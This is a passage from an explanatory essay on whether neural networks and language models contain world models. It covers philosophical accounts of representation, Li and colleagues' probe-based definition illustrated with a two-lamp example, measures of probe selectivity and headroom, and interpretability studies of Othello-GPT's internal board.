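Other philosophers reply that words can refer without the kind of connection that the octopus lacks. As Millière and Buckner describe, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen appeal to Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of past uses, even when the speaker knows little about the bearer or is badly mistaken. On this view, the word "Warsaw" in a network's output could refer to Warsaw because of how people have used it. Critics respond that a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a network can have such intentions. In any case, this reply is about the words a network produces, and a network could inherit a name from its training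 texts without having any internal state that represents the city.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" is meaningful without an object to refer to, and text is full of evidence about how concepts relate. For claims about the world, their view faces a version of Newman's objection. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, many different networks of concepts are internally consistent, and consistency does not determine which one describes our world.

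These replies make it hard to argue that training on text alone could never produce representations of the world, but they do not show that it has. On Williams's account, a correspondence with the world counts as representation only if it also explains success at some task, and the octopus's task was to send plausible messages. Whether a text-only network can represent coconuts therefore depends partly on what counts as success for it.

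### If Poland moved its capital

Shea proposes that a system's history determines what counts as success. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, and the habit persisted because many of those things were nutritious flies. A frog that catches a small black pellet instead has failed. This standard can come from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from how a behaviour helps an organism survive.

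Training is the obvious place to look for a language model's task. In the initial stage, which uses text alone, a false sentence counts as a mistake only if it was unlikely. In later training on human feedback, raters can mark an answer down because it is false. Williams argues that the two stages give a model different tasks.

Williams illustrates this by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear the news, so most still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write. On Williams's view, a model trained on human feedback about the truth of its answers has the first task, and one trained only to predict text has the second.

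Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing a model's immediate function, which is to predict the next token, from the further functions it may serve by doing so. Human feedback can give a model the further function of producing true statements, and its internal states can then misrepresent the world. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt can do the same for a short time. If a prompt lists several colour names with their correct numerical codes, the standard for the next answer depends on the colours themselves.

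The Polish example is less clear than it appears, because the raters may not have heard about the move either. If they hadn't, and the company collected new feedback, the raters would reward "Warsaw" and reinforce a false answer. Williams can reply that the existing model's standard comes from past feedback, when raters approved of "Warsaw" because it was the capital. This reply works well for facts that raters can easily look up. But if raters share a common misconception during training, their approval, rather than the truth, explains the model's answer. The case for a standard based on facts about the world is stronger when developers reward answers they can check independently of anyone's opinion.

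Training only on text doesn't show that a network lacks a world model. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring, from the fact that a network was trained to predict tokens, that it does nothing else. Representing the world might be a good way to predict text. In a later post about their own paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this is most plausible in formal domains such as board games, where changing a network's record of the board changes the moves it predicts. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, much as the number of characters determines where a line should end.

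Williams describes how the same could happen with geography. Suppose a text imitates someone who knows little about capitals. To predict the mistakes, a network might start with the real capitals and adjust its answer away from them, in which case it would succeed partly because it represented the world. Or it might rely directly on which words such writers use. The task in both cases is to predict text, so we cannot tell from the task which structure the network exploits.

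### Separating the world from the word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using cases in which the statistics of text don't match the facts about the world. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Similarly, Nigeria's capital is Abuja, but "Nigeria" may occur more often with "Lagos".

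The researchers would choose a layer and alter its activations in two ways. One alteration would bring the relations among the vectors closer to the real relations between countries and capitals, and the other would bring them closer to the pattern of which words occur together. If the network exploits the correspondence with the world, the first alteration should improve its performance more than the second, at least at some layer. The researchers could also weaken each match, and weakening the one the network exploits should reduce performance more.

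The measure of performance has to fit the model's training. For a model trained only on text, Williams would measure the probability it gives to the words people actually write. For a model also trained on human feedback, he would measure whether its answers are true. Here he departs from Harding, who also recommends testing whether an intervention harms performance but lets researchers choose the task. Existing work covers only part of this design, since Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the match with real locations but didn't compare it with a match to word statistics.

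The comparison is only as good as the statistics researchers choose as the rival. Suppose they use simple counts of which words occur together, and alter the activations so that the network's path from Australia leads to Sydney. The network will probably get worse at completing "The capital of Australia is", because most people who write that sentence continue with "Canberra". This would not show that the network's structure matches the world rather than the text, because a network that had only learned which words follow statements about capitals would get worse too.

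A more serious rival would include the statistics of whole sentences, which match the facts wherever most writers get them right. The experiment therefore needs common misconceptions or facts that have recently changed, like the imagined move to Kraków. Texts that imitate badly informed people would also help. If a network predicts their mistakes by starting from the real capitals and adjusting, damaging its representation of the real capitals should make those predictions worse too.

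An alteration may harm performance simply because it causes activations unlike any that the network normally produces. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to match the two alterations in size and check that neither disrupts unrelated predictions.

### Does a representation have to explain mistakes?

If internal structure explains success, a mismatch should sometimes explain failure, and Harding makes this a further criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* rejects the criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a representation can be capable of error even if researchers have never observed one, and an observed error can still be useful evidence.

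Millière and Buckner describe how to look for such evidence with grammar. Suppose a model predicts a plural verb for a singular subject, and a probe indicates that the activations encode the subject as plural. Researchers then shift the activations towards the singular and change nothing else. If the model now predicts the right verb, its mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject. We could test the "@@" illusion in the same way, by restoring the correct count and seeing whether the line break returns.

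Millière and Buckner add that the test needs an independent standard of correctness. In the grammatical example, we already know that the subject is singular and that the verb should agree with it. With capitals, the standard is part of what is in dispute. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and correcting the relation between "Australia" and its capital in the activations changes the answer to "Canberra". If the model was trained to give true answers, this would be good evidence that it had misrepresented Australia. But if it was trained only to predict text, "Sydney" might have been the right prediction, since the preceding text might have come from someone who didn't know the capital.

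## A definition of a world model that experiments can test

To test whether a network uses a correspondence, researchers have to choose a mapping, decide what counts as a match, and rule out trivial explanations for it. Li and colleagues turned these decisions into explicit conditions. Their basic definition links a network's activations to the state of the world, and each further condition rules out one way that link could be trivial.

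### Two lamps and a log

Suppose two lamps are off at the start, and each has a button that switches it on if it was off and off if it was on. In each of ten rounds, someone may press either button, both or neither. A log records the presses as twenty numbers, one for each button in each round, with 1 for a press and 0 for no press. A neural network receives the log and has to output 1 if both lamps are on at the end, and 0 otherwise.

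| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | the world | the room, including the lamps and the person pressing the buttons |
| *α* | the observation function, which produces data from the world | the logging of presses |
| *X* | the input | the twenty numbers |
| *Z* | the activations at some layer | three units |
| *Y* | the output | 1 or 0 |
| *M* | the world model | the states of the two lamps, as a pair of numbers |

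The layer *Z* divides the network into two parts, *f*<sub>1</sub> from *X* to *Z* and *f*<sub>2</sub> from *Z* to *Y*. Suppose that, after training, unit 1 has the value 1 when the first lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and unit 2 does the same for the second lamp. Unit 3 is a copy of unit 1 that later layers do not use. The network outputs 1 when the values of units 1 and 2 add up to more than 1.5.

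On Li and colleagues' definition, *Z* contains the world model *M* if there are simple functions *φ*<sub>1</sub>, from *W* to *M*, and *g*, from *Z* to *M*, such that

*φ*<sub>1</sub>(*w*) = *g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*α*(*w*)))

for every state *w* of the world. The equation compares two ways of finding out which lamps are on. One is to look at them (*φ*<sub>1</sub>). The other is to log the presses, run the first part of the network, and read units 1 and 2 with a probe (*g*). If the two always agree, the network contains a world model of the lamps.

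Without the word "simple", every network would contain a world model, because we could choose any *g* and define *φ*<sub>1</sub> as whatever the second method produces. Researchers therefore have to choose a class of permitted functions in advance. For *g*, the class could be linear functions, or functions that read a single unit. Choosing a class for *φ*<sub>1</sub> is harder, because nobody has a mathematical description of a whole room. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, and admit that this is vague.

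### Ruling out the input and the output

A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as *g* can recover it directly from the input. This condition excludes cases in which the data already contain the model, so that finding it in the activations is not evidence that the network constructed it.

The first lamp is on if someone has pressed its button an odd number of times, and no weighted sum of the log can determine this. For two rounds, a weighted sum has a constant *c* and weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. With no presses the lamp is off, so *c* = 0. With one press, in either round, it is on, so *w*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1. With two presses the sum is then 2, but it should be 0 because the lamp is off. If a linear probe can read the lamp's state from the activations, the network must have transformed the log in some useful way. But if the log recorded the lamp's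 state after every round, the last entry would give the answer and the model would not count as learned.

Ordinary data often contain more information about the world than one might expect. Suppose a network predicts a pendulum's next angle from its recent angles, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in the activations. The speed is roughly the difference between the last two angles divided by the time between them, which is a weighted sum of the input. Li and colleagues cite a general theorem by Floris Takens that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct an *n*-dimensional system, up to a smooth distortion. Counts of which words occur together also contain a rough linear model of some facts, including geographical ones, so more work is needed to show that a language model has learned geography in this sense.

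A network can also pass this test without any training. If the lamp game had only three rounds, it would have 64 possible logs, so a linear probe could read the lamps from a wide layer with random weights, just as it could fit fifty cities to random vectors. Li and colleagues suggest checking for this kind of problem by replacing *f*<sub>1</sub> with a random function and seeing whether the probe still succeeds.

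A world model is *emergent* if no function as simple as *g* can recover it from the output. This excludes cases in which the task makes the model unavoidable. If the network had to report the state of each lamp, it would be no surprise to find those states in the layer before the output. Our network reports only whether both lamps are on, and an output of 0 is compatible with three different combinations. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

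These conditions are harder to apply when the match is only approximate, as it is in nearly every real network. Suppose all four combinations of lamps are equally likely. Someone who sees only the output can guess that the first lamp is on when the output is 1 and off when it is 0, and will be right 75% of the time. A probe with 75% accuracy may therefore have detected only the output. Li and colleagues accept approximate matches as evidence for a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour, but they don't say how close a match has to be.

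### Testing whether the network uses the model

Unit 3 always matches the first lamp, and so does unit 1, but only unit 1 affects the output. A world model is *causally complete* if it fully determines the output, which means that there is a function *φ*<sub>2</sub> from *M* to *Y* such that

*φ*<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*z*)) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*).

Here *φ*<sub>2</sub> gives 1 if both lamps are on and 0 otherwise.

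If we checked this equation only on activations that the logs produce, a probe that read unit 3 instead of unit 1 would also pass, because the two units always have matching values there. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing activations that the data never produce, which requires an intervention. When the second lamp is on, changing the value of unit 1 changes the output, but changing unit 3 does not.

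Few models in large networks will be causally complete, so a weaker condition counts a world model as *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. The aspect has to vary, since any model could "determine" something that never changes. The unit that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable was causal in this sense, because it determined whether people judged the generated text favourable, though it didn't determine the next character.

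By this condition, the first lamp alone is not a causal world model, even though changing unit 1 sometimes changes the output. When the first lamp is on, the output also depends on the second. In cases where the second lamp is on, the first lamp determines the output. Li and colleagues call a model that works only in a subset of cases *local*. They introduced the idea for general-purpose systems and gave the beaker experiment as an example, since nothing suggests that the states of the beakers help explain what the network does with other texts.

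If we restrict the cases to those where the second lamp is on, the output equals the state of the first lamp, so the model is no longer emergent. The pair of lamps meets every condition without any restriction.

An intervention can fail even when the network uses a world model. In a transformer, *Z* has to include the activations for every token at a layer. If researchers change the lamp's value only at the last token, later layers may retrieve the old value from earlier tokens. The network may also build and use the model over several layers, so researchers may have to change it at more than one layer.

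### What a probe's score is worth

All of these conditions depend on a probe, so it matters how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for probes that label each word's part of speech using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed at this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

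A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, because it could learn almost any labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

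Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer relied more on word identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The lamp example has a related problem, because ten rounds allow over a million possible logs and hardly any would occur twice in a modest sample. If we gave each log a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new logs, so even a very powerful probe would look selective.

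A better control preserves the shortcut that researchers suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a written-out solution will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the solution succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All fifty main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

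Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the best score anyone could get from some restricted information, such as the wording of a prompt. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(*R*<sup>2</sup> − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where *R*<sup>2</sup> is the proportion of variance that the probe explains.

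Suppose a probe for the first lamp has an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.6. The log determines the lamp's state, so the ceiling is 1. If we take the network's output as the restricted information, the floor is 1/3, and the probe recovers (0.6 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 40% of the headroom.

The headroom can disappear because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. Suppose the restricted information is the log of the first nine rounds, and people press each button in each round with a probability of one half. The floor is then 0, since a press in the last round is as likely as not. If nobody ever pressed a button in the last round, the first nine rounds would determine the answer and the floor would rise to the ceiling. If instead the log's entry for the last round was wrong a quarter of the time, the ceiling would fall to 0.25, and a probe with that score would be as good as possible.

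Garg found a case like this in small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When the data changed so that sampling error mattered more than real differences between studies, a probe's score for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score did not indicate a worse representation. *Conditional probing* (2021) had earlier introduced a method that measures what activations add to a baseline, without a ceiling. When Garg applied the same idea to this case, the gain roughly halved, which would have wrongly suggested that the representation had become worse.

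The method also separates some published claims about language models. Probes for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's users had accuracies of 94% to 98%, but a classifier that saw only short sequences from the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better by comparison. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, they judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier based on wording did no better than chance. (For Othello, the verdict depends on how the probe describes the board.)

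A floor serves much the same purpose as Li and colleagues' requirement that a model be learned. They limit the functions that may be applied to the input, whereas Garg limits the information that any function may use. Both results depend on where the researcher sets the limit. Garg also sets the ceiling for language models to 1, because nobody can calculate the true value. A probe could recover all of the headroom from unit 3, so the method doesn't replace interventions.

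### How the conditions relate to the philosophical accounts

Li and colleagues describe a world model as a kind of homomorphic image of whatever produces the data, which is partly right. Like a homomorphism, *φ*<sub>1</sub> merges many different states of the world, since it leaves out who pressed the buttons and what colour the lamps are. But a homomorphism also preserves relations, whereas the equation requires only that the probe give the right values. Any structure those values preserve comes from the researcher's choice of *M*. A pair of lamps has very little structure to preserve, but if *M* consists of the coordinates of cities, correct values also give correct distances.

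The limits on *φ*<sub>1</sub> and *g* answer the problem Newman raised, because they stop researchers from constructing a relation to fit the result. The causal conditions alone don't prevent this. Sutter and colleagues intervened on activations and still obtained near-perfect matches with untrained networks, but those matches depended on unrestricted mappings.

The causal conditions cover only part of what Williams means by exploitation, because they require later layers to respond to the model but don't require that response to help the network succeed. Suppose a badly trained network outputs 1 when exactly one lamp is on. Its output is wrong for three of the four lamp combinations. Units 1 and 2 still fully determine that output, so the world model is causally complete, but on Williams's account the network has no success for the units to explain.

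*Representation in large language models* supports the more lenient verdict. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. The paper therefore requires a representation to enable robust behaviour related to its subject, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. This seems right for the lamps, because the natural explanation of the network's mistakes is that it tracks the lamps correctly but combines the information about them wrongly. But dropping the success requirement also removes one reason to say that the units are about the lamps.

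### Errors and targets

Suppose the log occasionally misses a press. Unit 1 then indicates that the first lamp is off when it is on. The unit is wrong if it is about the lamp, but right if it is about the log, which contains an even number of presses.

The definition does not settle which of these is correct, but it distinguishes the world from the data, which Li and colleagues say that research on probes often fails to do. The observation function also gives the representation a direction, as in Bartels's proposal, because the lamps affect the log and not the reverse. But whether the log contains an odd number of presses is also a simple function of the state of the room. If we choose that function as *φ*<sub>1</sub>, the equation holds without exception, while the match with the lamp is only approximate, so judged by fit alone, unit 1 is about the log.

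The definition also doesn't allow for a mistaken world model. If the equation must hold exactly, a network that misses one press has no world model of the lamps at all. Goldstein and Levinstein note a similar consequence of Fred Dretske's concept of information, on which a state can't carry the information that a lamp is off unless the lamp is off. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring that activations be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent a property.

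Allowing approximate matches permits exceptions but doesn't distinguish cases where the network misrepresents the lamp from cases where it doesn't represent the lamp at all. The local condition could even hide errors, because researchers could restrict the model to cases the network gets right. To prevent this, they would have to choose the probe and the range of cases before looking at the mistakes.

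### Predicting what a press would do

The effects of actions are central to world models in reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues leave them to future work. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) would not count their minimal case as a world model, because the paper excludes static representations, which encode what things are but not how they change.

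Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, provide a condition that could fill the gap. Let *r* be the function that takes a state of the world, *s*, to the network's internal state. Let *f* be the real effect of an action *a*, and *f̂* the effect that the network predicts. The model is faithful only if

*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

for every state and action. If the first lamp is on and the second is off, for example, the internal state is (1, 0). Pressing the first button and encoding the result gives (0, 0), so the network's prediction from (1, 0) should also be (0, 0). This is closer to a true homomorphism than Li and colleagues' equation, because it preserves the way that actions connect states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider add that *r* must not merge any states, a stricter requirement than Li and colleagues', who allow a model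 to leave things out.

A probe can't detect whether the condition holds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a planner on a simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They gave the planner the exact state of the system but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, while the predictions and the planner's performance both got worse. They also tested three trained systems on this task and two other simple ones, and none solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. When the systems worked from images of the cart and pole, their predictions went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

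These systems have a separate component that predicts the effects of actions, so *f̂* is easy to find. Our lamp network has no such component. We could add a press to the log and run the network again, but it would process the press as if it had already happened, rather than predict its effect from the stored state. To apply the condition to an ordinary language model, researchers would first have to find a part of the network that functions as *f̂*.

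### Bridge principles

According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), a system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions. First, the system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. Second, the model tracks the property without merely memorising examples. Third, bridge principles connect the model to the target. Fourth, the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

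Bridge principles are stable links between parts of a model and parts of a target. For the lamp network, they would include the sensors that record the presses and a rule that turns the output into a message such as "both lamps are on". The network's state is about these particular lamps because the sensors are attached to them. If someone moved the device to another room, its weights would stay the same but its target would change. An adequate model may misrepresent its target in some respects, as long as it predicts the property well enough for the system's purposes. For example, the network could miss a press and still have a model of the lamps.

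We can test the requirement not to memorise by changing the log in ways that don't affect the property, which shouldn't change the system's answer. For example, shuffling the rounds or adding two presses of the same button would leave the lamps in the same final states. A network that had learned to track whether the number of presses was odd or even would pass this test, but a look-up table of training logs would usually fail.

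Freeborn disagrees with Li and colleagues mainly about the probe. Freeborn counts bridge principles as part of the system only if its designers fix them before use and they operate automatically. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards is evidence about what the model contains but isn't part of what the system can do. On Li and colleagues' basic definition, unit 3 is enough for a world model because a researcher can read it, but for Freeborn it contributes nothing to the system's understanding unless something in the device uses it.

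This boundary is hard to draw. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network learns a function that defines the surface of a torus, a ring shape with one hole. A separate program then reconstructs the surface from the network's outputs and counts the holes. Freeborn includes this program in the system that understands the shape, but also describes the reconstruction as a tool of the human investigator. If attaching a program is enough, we could connect a probe on unit 3 to a display and give the device a new ability without changing the network. Freeborn mentions a stronger requirement, that the parts work together as a single reliable system. This could prevent such additions from counting, but it is unclear whether the torus example would meet it.

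Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a model understands human language, and the second is whether that gives it any understanding of the world. The lamp network's sensors connect it directly to the lamps, but a language model's inputs connect it only to text. In Li and colleagues' analysis of the Amazon reviews, the observation function covers everything from the reviewer's feelings to the finished text, so a single equation connects those feelings to a unit in the network. On Freeborn's approach, researchers would have to separately establish the link from the unit to the text and the link from the text to the reviewer.

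## Board positions inside networks trained on Othello and chess moves

A complete list of the moves in a board game determines the position exactly. Researchers can therefore calculate the position a network should represent after every move and compare it with what a probe finds. Most of this work concerns Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves.

### Why a list of moves hides the board

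Two people play Othello with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Four discs, two of each colour, start in the centre, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

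At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Suppose Black plays C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it white. Black then plays D3, which traps D4 between D3 and D5 and turns it back to black. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, although D4 does not appear in the move list "C5, C4, D3".

White's legal replies depend on these colours. Freeborn observes that a move's legality depends on the discs across the whole board rather than on any simple feature of the previous move. A network given only the list of moves must therefore compute the colours in some form or find another way to predict legal moves.

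### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. One version of the network learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

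On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers retrained the network without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Some positions in the missing games can also arise from other openings, so the result rules out memorised lists of moves but not memorised positions.

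The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe might work out some of the board itself. Its high error on the untrained network shows that it can't do so from just any encoding of the moves, but the trained network might only store the moves in a form that makes this easier.

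The intervention is better evidence. The researchers chose a square and adjusted the last token's activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as a different colour. They repeated this at every later layer, because each layer partly restored the original colour using information from earlier tokens. For an edited board with eight legal moves, for example, they compared those moves with the network's top eight predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged.

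They also edited boards into positions that no legal game could reach. The network still predicted the moves that the rules would allow, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This result counts against the idea that the activations represent only the history of moves, because these boards have no possible history.

### Mine and yours

Whether linear probes failed turned out to depend on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In the same network, linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white.

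A little algebra shows why. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

*c* = *mt*,

where 1 stands for black and −1 for white. If the network encodes *m* and *t* along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, because a change of turn has to reverse the effect of *m*. If all four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum is no better than tossing a coin. Empty squares are easier to identify. If about 46% of squares are empty, a probe that recognises all of them and tosses a coin for the rest will score about 73%, close to what the linear black-and-white probes achieved. A nonlinear probe can calculate the product.

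Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, so both sets carry the same information. But a linear mapping connects the activations to only one set. Othello-GPT therefore illustrates Frigg's point that a thing has a structure only under a description. Someone who claims that the network shares the board's structure has to specify which labels that structure contains.

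There are good independent reasons for labeling discs "mine" and "yours", although choosing new labels after the old ones have failed may look like Newman's construction, in which we search for a relation until one fits. With these labels, the rule for legal moves is the same for both players: an empty square, then a line of your discs, then one of mine. A network that encodes discs this way can use one set of weights for both players. Some of the network's attention heads also attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

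Nanda and colleagues also tested the new labels with interventions. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a single vector to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, and adding a vector to erase a disc left 0.02. Without the edits, the average was about 2.7 in both cases. The episode led them to warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. For example, a neuron whose output was the square of a distance could be called a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

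The network can't work out the board by replaying the game move by move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It first combines information about which squares players have used. After the first round of attention, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also found directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the direction for one such disc, the network predicted the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors instead of 1.69.

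The network seems to predict legal moves using both its internal representation of the board and some shortcuts. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods work when the board is nearly full, since more of the remaining squares are legal. Yet editing the internal board still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

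### How much the network adds to the list of moves

Many discs still have their original colour, so a probe could get much of the board right even if the network never worked out any flips. In October 2026, Garg measured how much by giving a classifier the move number, the position of a square, and whether, when and by which player a disc had been placed there, but no information about flips. The classifier's accuracy is the floor for judging a probe, and the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

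| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe's accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 80% | 74% | below the floor |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The baseline accuracy is high mainly because empty squares are easy to classify. On occupied squares alone, the classifier was right only about 65% of the time. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" must therefore be using the effects of flips, which are what the network adds to a record of who played where.

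The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates what the network encodes. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. The nonlinear probes of Li, Hopkins and colleagues were right on 98.3% of squares, which would recover about 91% of the gap between the same floor and perfect accuracy. But Garg notes that a classifier with a rough method for guessing flips would raise the floor and lower all these shares.

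Garg's tests also include games in which a player misses a turn. The list of moves doesn't record this, so a network that assigned odd moves to Black and even moves to White would assign moves to the wrong player after a missed turn. The network has to infer from the position that the same player is moving again. Its top prediction was legal in 98.67% of these cases, compared with 99.94% of all positions.

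### Relations between squares

Reading each square correctly is different from matching the relations between squares, such as which ones are neighbours. A linear probe for the board is just a list of 192 directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for something more organised. Their probe learns one vector *r<sub>s</sub>* for each square and one vector *f<sub>c</sub>* for each possible content (mine, yours or empty). A linear map turns the network's activations into a matrix *B*, and the score for content *c* on square *s* is

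*r<sub>s</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*Bf<sub>c</sub>*.

The probe uses the same three content vectors for every square on the board. It reached 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters as the linear probe. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

The accuracy is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems. If the square vectors have 64 dimensions, one for each square, the probe is a linear probe written in another form, and Lee and colleagues recovered the ordinary linear probes almost exactly from it. Using two dimensions for the contents doesn't really restrict the probe either, since two numbers are enough to choose between three options. In the version they used for interventions, the square vectors had 52 dimensions, a modest reduction from 64.

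The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. Lee and colleagues plotted the vectors and found a saddle-shaped surface with the board's rows and columns in order, although no one had given the probe this layout. However, Li, Hopkins and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid even in probes for an untrained network, so some of the pattern may come from the games.

It is also unclear whether the network uses this layout. The interventions changed only what was on a square, so they show that later layers respond to the contents, but not whether they respond to how the vectors for different squares are related. In Mallory's terms, the arrangement of the squares could still be analogue structure, which mirrors the target without any computation acting on it.

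In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide better evidence that the network's encoding reflects the structure of the game. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and an isomorphic version with scrambled square names, in which the token that usually means C5, for example, might mean G2. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a rotation chosen to align them. Part of this increase comes from fitting the rotation, since a rotation in 512 dimensions could bring 192 random directions to a similarity of 0.68.

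Chawla and colleagues therefore tested a single rotation on new games. They fitted it to pairs of activations from the two versions, gave the network an ordinary game, and rotated its activations partway through. The network then predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly when they rotated any layer but the last. So the network encodes the position the same way in both versions, apart from a rotation, although they use different tokens for each square.

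The shared encoding extends to games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit this variant's encoded boards almost as well as probes trained on the variant itself. We therefore can't infer from a linear probe's success which rules the network applies to the board it has encoded.

### Does the network have only a collection of local rules?

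In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined individual neurons. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4, and it then updates the encoded colours of B4, C4 and D4. Neurons in later layers respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. These findings suggest an objection to the claim that the network has a world model, because it may have only a large collection of local rules and no general grasp of the game.

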